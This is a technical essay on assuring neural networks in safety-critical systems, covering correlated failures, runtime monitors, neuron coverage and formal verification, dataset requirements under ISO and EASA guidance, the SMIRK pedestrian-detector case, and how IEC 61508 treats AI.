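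Pai works through a real design problem, a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The network examines 12 pictures during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. Pai's safety analysis allows the system to miss the sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. If errors are independent and the network misses the sign in 10% of pictures, the binomial formula gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for seven or more misses, so even a fairly poor network would meet the limit. But if low sun makes the network miss the sign in all 12 pictures whenever it misses it in one, the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

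Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent and therefore uses the formula only to set requirements, which engineers must verify on realistic sequences. Confirming the limit directly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign, which is a lot of testing but possible. The limit is lenient because the pilots are still the main protection.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs an assessor can support with evidence. When they allowed successive results to depend on each other, failure-free results first raised this confidence but eventually lowered it towards zero, because a very long run of successes may also come from easy conditions. This is a worst case with illustrative numbers, but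 it is a good reason not to count frames as independent trials.

### Two channels and their shared failures

Suppose the cell has two different detectors, either of which can stop the arm, and each misses a person who enters with probability 10⁻³. If they fail independently, both miss the same person with probability 10⁻⁶. The team could confirm 10⁻³ for each detector with 3,000 trials, but confirming 10⁻⁶ directly for the pair would take 3 million. If the team tests the detectors only separately, the 10⁻⁶ figure depends on the assumption that they fail independently.

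If the detectors share a tenth of their failures, the probability that both miss is

0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The second detector now makes the guard ten times less likely to fail, instead of a thousand times. The fraction of failures shared by both detectors would have to fall to 0.1% for the guard's failure probability to reach even 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Separate development does not ensure such a low fraction. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version is evidence that the input is hard and that the other version may fail too. Suppose 1% of entries are hard (a kneeling person in a dark coat, for example), and each detector misses 10% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each detector then misses 10⁻³ of all entries. Both miss 1% × 10% × 10% of all entries, again 10⁻⁴, although neither detector influences the other.

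Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures for conventional software in 1986. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, so if failures were independent, two average versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Coincident failures were far more frequent, and independence was rejected at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers confirmed the result.

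A short test can miss coincident failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, and coincident failures occur at 10⁻⁵ an hour. After a year of testing, the team has most likely seen no coincident failures, so it assumes the versions fail independently and claims a coincident failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is several hundred times too low.

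There is less direct evidence for neural networks. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran (2020) ran experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to examine what he calls the naive view that two diverse classifiers can confirm each other's results. Digits are much simpler than people in a factory, so such experiments can't supply the shared fraction for a camera guard. There is reason to expect a high one, because two teams may train different networks on the same pictures, with the same gaps and labelling mistakes. If nobody in those pictures kneels, both networks may miss a kneeling operator. To claim credit for the second network, a team would have to measure how often the two fail together, especially on hard cases.

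### Letting a runtime monitor carry the integrity level

Another option is to require less of the network. Salako and Muhammad describe an arrangement of doer, checker and fallback, in which the learned component proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback brings the system to a safe state after a rejection. If engineers build the checker and fallback by conventional methods, those parts can carry the integrity level. A note in IEC's draft for the third edition of IEC 61508 also allows the SIL concept for hardware that runs any class of AI algorithm.

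Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required anything the network has classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare made a nearby pedestrian disappear from the network's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs.

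Catching 29 of 31 failures reduces their number by a factor of 15, which is near the bottom of the SIL 1 range for protection on demand. But the sample is small, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. At the lower end, the factor is less than five, which is too low for SIL 1.

The two failures that the monitor missed are more worrying than the percentage. In both, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang regard this as a gap in the specification and propose another rule, that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can check that rule in a simulator, which has a record of what every object is. A car on the road can't check it, because it has no such record and relies on the network to identify objects.

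A checker avoids this problem only if it can detect the hazard without recognising the object, as the radar on the taxiing airliner can. In the robot cell, a pressure-sensitive floor could detect an operator who is already inside when the power returns, because it responds to weight and doesn't have to tell a person from a forgotten coat. The floor would then carry the integrity level, and the camera wouldn't need one. On a motorway, a checker that brakes for every object would brake for a plastic bag, which could cause a rear-end collision. To avoid that, the checker has to distinguish the bag from a child, so its developers would again have to verify a perception system.

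## Can neuron coverage or formal proof replace code coverage?

A single picture can achieve full code coverage of a neural network, so researchers have instead proposed measuring how many of its neurons the tests activate, or how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the tests sample. Others try to prove mathematically that the network can't break a stated rule.

### Neuron coverage on a four-neuron network

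Suppose a robot arm slides along a 4-metre rail while an operator works beside it. A network receives the arm's position a and the operator's position b, in metres, and outputs the highest speed at which the arm may move. Each of its four neurons turns negative results into zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit):

- n₁ = max(0, a − b)
- n₂ = max(0, b − a)
- n₃ = max(0, n₁ + n₂)
- n₄ = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 2)

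The output is n₃ − n₄. Since n₁ + n₂ is the gap between arm and operator, the arm may move at 1 metre per second when the gap is 1 metre, and never faster than 2 metres per second.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. With a threshold of 0, two tests are enough for this network:

| Test | a | b | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Speed allowed |
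|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Test 1 activates n₁ and n₃, which is 50% coverage. Test 2 adds n₂ and n₄, which makes 100%.

If training had instead produced max(0, a − 2) for n₁, this neuron would no longer depend on where the operator is. Coverage would still be 100%, and both tests would still give the right speeds because the operator happens to stand at 2 metres in test 1. But with the arm and the operator both at 4 metres, the network would let the arm move at full speed right next to a person.

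Researchers have tried to make the measure stricter. k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If training covered the whole rail and k is 4, the two tests reach 8 of 16 sections, so coverage drops to 50%.

Another refinement adapts MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion for aircraft code, to neighbouring layers. According to *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the tool DeepCover introduced it. It requires pairs of tests in which one neuron switches on or off, the rest of its layer stays the same, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. For n₁ and n₄, the positions (2, 2) and (4, 1) are such a pair. Two layers of 1,000 neurons would need a million such pairs.

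Surprise adequacy compares the network's internal outputs on a test with those on the training data. If the arm was never to the right of the operator during training, n₁ was always zero, so a test with n₁ = 3 would be surprising. Surprise coverage checks whether the tests range from familiar to very unfamiliar inputs.

### Does higher coverage find more errors?

DeepXplore was also a method for generating tests. Pei and colleagues used five datasets and three networks for each, 15 networks in all. They started from an input that all three networks put in the same class c, then changed it step by step to increase

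Σ Fᵢ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fⱼ(x) is one network's confidence in class c, the sum is over the other two networks, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. This pushes one network to disagree with the others while raising coverage. Nobody has to label the new input, because a disagreement means that at least one network is wrong.

The method found thousands of errors. One steering network correctly steered left for a picture of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The generated tests also had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

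That doesn't show that coverage found the errors, because the search also targeted disagreements. Zenan Li and colleagues made this objection in 2019. They found that adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. They thought the reported success probably came from the adversarial search rather than from high coverage.

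Dong and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 25 metrics on 100 networks and found that improving coverage did not help make a network more robust. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a term that increased neuron coverage to existing attack algorithms. The resulting test suites found fewer defects and were more biased towards certain classes, and their inputs were less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated neuron, k-multisection and surprise coverage with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

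Defenders replied that the early criteria measured the wrong thing. Neurons have continuous outputs and work together, so counting them one by one as on or off discards most of the information. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) therefore proposed a measure called NLC, which looks at how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. For a layer of m neurons it is

NLC = (1/m²) Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

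summed over all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself. The covariance (cov) is large when two outputs vary widely and together. The proposal reports that NLC correlates well with the diversity of the tests and their ability to reveal faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the team still has the first two tests. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't tell when it has tested enough. An assessor couldn't set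 a pass mark for such a measure, but it may still help a program that searches for varied tests.

The most recent evidence comes from language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs that cause errors with inputs containing harmless noise. The noisy inputs are a good control because any new input tends to raise coverage. The inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. The coverage criteria did track the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs (4.56% according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Camera networks may behave differently, but earlier studies of image networks had similar results.

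### Covering the operating conditions

A tester can also ignore the neurons and divide the ODD into conditions. For the camera that guards the robot cell, the team might list these:

- Light: daylight, lamps, dusk or glare
- Posture: standing, bending, kneeling or lying
- Clothing: reflective vest, light or dark
- Visibility: whole body, partly hidden or mostly hidden
- Distance: near, middle or far

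That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations. If the team only requires every pair of conditions to occur together in at least one test, 16 tests are enough. Testers of ordinary software often work this way, because many faults depend on only one or two conditions.

A network may fail only when three conditions coincide, such as glare, kneeling and dark clothing. A set of 16 tests can include at most 16 of the 48 combinations of light, posture and clothing. One picture per combination is also far too few to estimate an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in each of the 432 combinations, the team needs about 300 independent pictures of each, with no misses, or about 130,000 in total.

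The bigger weakness is that someone has to think of the conditions. If the network relies on the reflective stripe of a safety vest, the team will find out only if clothing is on the list. Input Domain Coverage avoids the need for a list by training a second network to compress the inputs into a few features and then testing combinations of those features. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. But the features need not match anything in a safety requirement, so an assessor may not be able to tell whether "kneeling" is among them.

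### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification covers every input in a region at once. For example, the correct version of the rail network might be required to keep the arm at or below 1 metre per second when the arm and the operator are both on the last metre of the rail.

1. The engineer states the input region: a and b both lie between 3 and 4.
2. The engineer states the output property: the speed is at most 1.
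3. The solver computes bounds. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, n₁ and n₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2 and n₄ is 0. On these bounds the speed could be as high as 2, which proves nothing yet.
4. The solver splits the problem. If a ≥ b, then n₂ = 0 and the speed equals n₁, which is at most 1. If a < b, then n₁ = 0 and the speed equals n₂, which is also at most 1.

The bounds in step 3 were too loose because they allowed n₁ and n₂ to be 1 at the same time, which is impossible. After the split, the property holds for all of the infinitely many positions in the region. For the faulty network, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a = 4 and b = 4 with a speed of 2. The two tests with 100% neuron coverage had missed this fault.

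Each neuron that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases. The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu drone network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues made the problem manageable with the Reluplex solver, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex at first lets variables violate the ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repairs keep failing.

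### ACAS Xu, then and now

ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are five physical quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. One property Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write each part of this property as a range of numbers.

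*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much formal verification tools have improved. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems, made by applying four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each. The original solvers took from seconds to days and left some problems unsolved. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

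A counterexample may not be a collision, so the engineers have to look at the encounter and decide whether the network is wrong or the property is too strict. For an assessor, even a list of 47 violations is more useful than a coverage percentage, because each violation is a specific situation that a pilot can judge.

The same approach works for some sensor data. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One type of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when certain inputs stay within theirs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems.

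The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties for it. But the network's size is a poor guide to how useful a proof is, because these properties cover only small changes to particular images.

### Why proof covers so little for a camera

Without a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels, a solver can't check that a network misses no pedestrian. Researchers therefore start from one correctly classified picture x and prove local robustness, which means that every picture x′ close to x gets the same answer:

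if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then class(x′) = class(x).

The taxiing airliner's pedestrian detector takes images of 2,048 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels. If each pixel may change by at most one level up or down, a single proof covers about 3²⁰⁴⁸ (10⁹⁷⁷) images, far more than any test campaign could. But these images all look the same to a person, so the proof is no evidence of how the detector will handle a different pedestrian.

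The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses a more physical change, a small movement of the camera. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of such a movement. A camera on an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second moves 33 centimetres between frames, more than 30,000 times as far.

Robustness is harder to prove for larger input changes, and training a network to make proofs easier usually lowers its accuracy. In one set of classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes, when pixels could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, a network classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the solver could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same type classified 57.2% correctly, and the solver could prove 35.5% both correct and robust.

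Engineers can get physical inputs back by training a second network to generate camera pictures from a few numbers, such as the distance to a car ahead, and then verifying both networks as one. In the competition's version, five numbers control the generator's output, and the task is to prove that the other network estimates the distance correctly from the pictures. The two best tools proved 8 of 21 properties and refuted 12. Such a proof holds for every picture the generator can produce within the stated range, but it doesn't cover low sun on a wet road if the generator never produces that scene. The team therefore also needs evidence that the generated pictures match what the real camera records.

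### Can an assessor trust the solver?

Proofs also depend on the program that produces them. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds every result, so a property proved by a narrow margin may fail in operation. Solvers also contain bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require every solver to output its proof so that a separate program can check it. This would greatly help an assessor, because a checker can be much simpler than a solver.

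### What an assessor could accept

For ACAS Xu or the rail network, proof can expose unintended functions better than code coverage if the properties fully describe the intended behaviour and the input regions include everything the sensors can report. The proof should also account for rounding. It still doesn't check whether the sensor readings are accurate, so if the sensor reports the operator at 2 metres when he is at 4, a correct network may allow a dangerous speed.

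For the camera guard, the table of operating conditions is more useful than neuron coverage or formal proof. An assessor can check the table for missing rows and ask for a measured miss rate for each row. Formal proofs about pixel changes can support a narrow claim, such as that slight sensor noise will not change the network's output on the images examined. Neuron coverage shouldn't count towards acceptance, although developers may use it to choose more varied tests. The code that runs the network still needs ordinary code coverage.

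## Can training data count as safety evidence?

An assessor of the camera guard can ask for a measured miss rate for each row in a table of operating conditions. The developers then need correctly labeled pictures for every row, and they have to show that these are the right pictures. Newer standards treat this work as part of the safety evidence because the dataset partly serves as the specification, which ordinary software would have in written form.

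### How a dataset replaces part of a specification

Nobody can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so for a detector on a taxiing airliner, the people who label the training images decide in practice who counts as one. If they draw a box around a mechanic lying under a wheel but not around a pair of legs behind a baggage cart, training pushes the network to do the same.

A mistake in a label can hurt someone just as a mistake in a requirement can, even though labels cover only the pictures in the dataset. The dataset therefore needs its own written requirements, checks against them, and configuration control, meaning the team numbers every version and records which version each network was trained on. Without that record, someone who corrects 300 labels can't tell whether the network on the aircraft learned from the old labels or the new ones.

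*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars, describes a shift towards treating datasets as safety-critical, like code. It also finds that few publications turn general dataset properties into measurable limits that engineers can trace to a safety requirement.

### Five properties and a check for each

The documents use slightly different lists of properties, but these five cover most of them:

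| Property | Meaning | Example requirement for the airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data come from the intended use | Every picture shows an apron or taxiway, from the height of the aircraft's camera |
| Completeness | The data include all the operating conditions | Every combination of weather, light, pose and distance has at least 299 pictures |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Each box contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |
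| Balance | No important group is too rare to learn from | At least 5% of the people in the training pictures use a wheelchair |
| Representativeness | The proportions match operation | The share of night pictures in the test set is within 2 percentage points of the share of taxiing done at night |

Balance and representativeness conflict. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the people on the apron, a training set with 5% wheelchair users is balanced but not representative. The team can train on the balanced set and weight the test results to match the proportions in operation. If the network misses 10% of wheelchair users and 0.5% of everyone else, the weighted miss rate is about 0.55%. This is the correct average, but it doesn't show the 10% miss rate for wheelchair users, so an assessor needs both figures.

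### The data lifecycle in cars and aircraft

For the airliner, the work could run as follows:

1. The team specifies the data, starting from the operational design domain (ODD).
2. It collects pictures and records the source of each. If they all come from one airport, the network may rely on that airport's lighting.
3. Labellers draw the boxes, using a written guide that covers cases such as the legs behind the baggage cart.
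4. The team splits the pictures into training, validation and test sets.
5. Reviewers and programs verify the data against the requirements, at every stage and not just at the end.
6. After release, the team maintains the dataset. A new airport or a new design of reflective vest can make it out of date.

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO's specification for AI in cars, covers a similar lifecycle. Its headings run from a safety analysis of the dataset through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the aim is to find insufficiencies in the data that could affect the system's safety and propose countermeasures. The dataset requirements follow from the safety requirements for the AI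 system.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. Under Objective DA-04, the applicant should write requirements for the data's relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and protection against corruption, and for the independence of the datasets. Objectives DM-01 to DM-07 cover data collection, labelling, preparation, splitting and verification. The applicant should be able to trace each dataset to its source and reproduce every operation performed on the data.

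ISO and EASA differ most in how they handle safety analysis. ISO makes it a separate step, whereas EASA has no separate data objective for it but requires applicants to pass new data requirements back to the system's safety assessment. ISO also includes maintenance in the data clause, while EASA covers changes after release elsewhere. EASA's paper is more concrete about checks. For completeness, it suggests dividing the ODD into small blocks along each operating parameter and counting the data points in each block. For simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, it names standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. It doesn't specify how many data points are enough.

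### Why the test set must be independent

A test is supposed to estimate how the network will handle people it has never seen. Suppose the team films one mechanic for ten seconds at 30 frames a second and randomly assigns 80% of the 300 frames to training and 20% to testing. Nearly every test frame then has an almost identical neighbour in the training set. This is a form of leakage, and it means the network can pass the test by memorising this mechanic.

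Leakage can make a poor network look good. If a network misses 5% of new people but only 0.1% of near-copies of its training pictures, and 90% of the test pictures are near-copies, the measured miss rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

The true rate is more than eight times higher. To prevent this, the team has to keep all the frames from a recording in the same set, and preferably all the data from each person and airport too. EASA says that in safety-related applications the test set should share no data points with the other two sets, though it may accept some overlap for less critical applications. Neighbouring frames are different data points, so that rule alone would still allow them to be split between sets. The team's own requirements therefore have to define independence more strictly.

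A test set also becomes less reliable when a team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a network. If 20 versions each miss 1% of people, with errors on different pictures, each should miss about 10 people on 1,000 test pictures, each showing one person. The luckiest version will typically miss about 5. A team that picks this version and reports its score will claim a miss rate of 0.5%. The team needs to test it on new pictures to find out that the true rate is still 1%.

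### How many pictures does a grid of conditions need?

For the airliner, the team might list five kinds of weather, four light levels, six poses and five distances:

5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations.

Showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence requires 299 pictures of each combination without a miss, according to the zero-failure formula. The grid has 600 combinations, so it requires 600 × 299 = 179,400 pictures in total.

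Even a good network would probably fail this test. If it misses 0.1% of people in every combination, a tenth of the allowed rate, the chance of no miss in 299 pictures is 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%. About 155 of the 600 combinations would contain at least one miss. The team can't retest those until they pass, because a combination on which the network performs badly would eventually pass by luck. The team can decide in advance to allow one miss per combination, but it would then need 473 pictures of each, or 283,800 in total, and about 49 combinations would still fail.

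The pictures must also be independent, and the grid leaves out a lot:

- Clothing, wheelchairs, people partly hidden behind equipment, and dirt on the lens. Adding three kinds of clothing and three degrees of visibility makes 5,400 combinations and 1.6 million pictures.
- Differences within a combination. "Rain" includes both drizzle and a downpour that hides the far side of the apron.
- Pictures without people, which the team needs in order to measure false alarms.
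- Conditions that nobody thought of.

EASA considers it impossible to list every background that could appear in an image. A dataset that fills every cell in a grid of listed conditions is therefore good evidence about those conditions but weak evidence about anything else.

### SMIRK, an open safety case for a pedestrian detector

Most manufacturers keep their safety evidence confidential. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its evidence in full, and the software is public too. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a car simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York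 for building safety arguments about machine learning.

The team wrote 20 data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the data must include pedestrians at distances of 10 to 100 metres and speeds of 0 to 15 km/h. A matrix links most of the system's safety requirements to the data requirements that support them. The simulator then ran 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, 4,928 in all, plus 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Four of the figures are men, three are women and one is a child. This mix roughly matches fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, but with more women to reduce bias.

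Borg and colleagues kept whole figures apart when they split the data. A man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes went into the development data. The final verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the network ran the final tests, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
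|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker figure accounted for 92% of the additional misses. The development data had only casual and business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected his work clothes as unfamiliar. The dataset as a whole met the requirement to include every type of pedestrian, but the part used for training did not. If the team had mixed the figures across the sets, the test might not have revealed this.

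Borg and colleagues first state the requirement in the last row as allowing two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but their results use a limit of 3%. The complete system's 2.3% is within the 3% limit but not the original 1%. Their conclusion that the system meets all its requirements is therefore doubtful for that row.

In 25 driving tests with pedestrians, the system always started braking at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two tests. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. Better training data wouldn't have prevented that collision.

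The team admits several gaps. The operational design domain (ODD) has one empty rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, who is always upright. Almost nothing in the background varies except the clouds, so the network saw very few kinds of object that are not people. The team considers it an open question how to write data requirements for such negative examples in a simulator. The verification set has 208,884 pictures but only three human figures, so the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of pictures.

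### What MLEAP found on completeness and representativeness

EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting objectives like these. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, and the agency used the project's first findings in the concept paper, according to EASA (2024).

The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* breaks completeness and representativeness into more than 15 factors and reviews more than 80 references. The consortium tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. One method it studied compresses each picture to two or three numbers and plots the results, so an empty region of the plot may reveal missing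 data.

Most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate even a few of the factors. The results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis, and the experiments on speech produced no useful results. The consortium nevertheless calls the results encouraging and dismisses few of the methods. It recommends using both the ODD to decide what data to collect and the trained network's errors to find what is still missing.

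No tool can yet certify an image dataset as complete. The assessor's evidence consists of several partial measurements and an expert's explanation of why they are enough, which another expert could dispute.

### Wrong labels, rare events and synthetic pictures

Human labellers make mistakes, which *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) sorts into errors of completeness, accuracy and consistency, with causes that include vague guidelines and fatigue. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, 78% of the combinations in the 600-cell grid will contain at least one wrong label, and even a perfect network will seem to fail there. Errors that labellers share with the network are more dangerous. A labeller may overlook a person in a dark coat at night for the same reason the network does, and the test then counts the miss as correct.

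The usual reply is to specify the labelling better and check it twice. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes templates that set measurable limits and describe exceptional scenes before labelling starts. It maps the templates to 18 known types of error, which shows which types they address but not how many errors they prevent. Practitioners in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) say that rare and ambiguous cases expose most of the weaknesses in labelling requirements, and these are often the cases that matter most for safety. A second labeller helps less in such cases, because both labellers may overlook the same person.

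Data on rare events is hard to collect. If a person is lying on a snowy apron at night in one of every million taxi operations, an airline with 2,000 operations a day would need about 400 years to record 299 cases. Teams can stage such scenes with actors or dummies. Car makers also collect errors from vehicles on the road, relabel them and retrain the network, a loop that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. But when a network misses someone, the loop only works if a driver or another sensor notices.

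Simulators can produce any number of rare scenes and label them automatically. These labels still need checking. In one SMIRK picture, a pixel or so below a pedestrian's arm made the official box much too large, and the test counted a reasonable detection as false. The larger worry is that simulated scenes may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network. A team can test for this by comparing miss rates on real and simulated pictures of the same conditions. If the rates agree in ordinary rain and at dusk, the simulated results for a snowy night become more credible, though nobody has checked that case directly.

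EASA says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the limits of what the aircraft can do. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate existing model. That model can supply all the test data, much as the collision avoidance table can for the ACAS Xu drone networks.

### Can good data guarantee a good network?

Statistical learning theory tries to derive a guarantee from the amount of training data. One bound in EASA's paper limits the gap between a network's error rate in training and in operation:

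gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training pictures, δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns a network of that design can fit. The airliner's detector has 131,136 weights. If d is about the same, which is only a rough assumption, a million pictures limit the gap to 60 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 16 billion pictures.

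Sharper bounds exist. The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise ones for moderately sized networks, but its results for deep networks were inconclusive. A bound calculated from independent test pictures doesn't depend on the size of the network, so test data can support a claim about the miss rate that training data can't. Good training data make a good network more likely, and records of the data help engineers find the cause when the network fails. But two networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights may miss different people, so an assessor who has accepted the dataset still has to test each network.

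## What does the generic standard, IEC 61508, allow?

An assessor can weigh a learned component's datasets and miss rates only if the governing standard allows such a component. For the robot cell, that standard is IEC 61508 or its machinery version. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates most of today's neural networks, and readers disagree about whether it bans them. A 2024 technical report and the draft third edition are clearer, but part of their answer depends on a document that committees are still writing.

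### One entry in a table of techniques

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its annexes list techniques for each stage of development and grade them at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A team may still skip a highly recommended technique or use one that is not recommended, but it should record its reasons and agree them with the assessor.

The software architecture table in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes the entry "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table grades this technique as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. The robot guard needs SIL 2, so the camera network would be "not recommended" if the entry applies to it.

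Analog Devices takes it as guidance on AI in general. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as "previously forbidden" in an industry that works under IEC 61508.

The neighbouring entries in the table suggest a narrower reading. They include error-detecting codes, retrying after a fault, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, all of which concern how a program copes with faults while it runs. An AI technique for fault correction might detect a failed beam in the light curtain and work out how to keep the guard running without it, whereas a camera network that detects people does not correct faults.

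The phrase "artificial intelligence" doesn't settle the matter either. Peter Ladkin, writing for Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, recalls that in the 1980s AI researchers made considerable progress with expert systems, which apply rules written by people, while interest in neural networks was growing.

The wording of a related standard also counts against reading IEC 61508 as a ban on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article by the consultancy Kenexis, quotes a condition in IEC 61511, the process-plant standard, that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". According to The 61508 Association, the same IEC subcommittee maintains both standards. The subcommittee could presumably have written a similar exclusion into IEC 61508 if it had wanted one.

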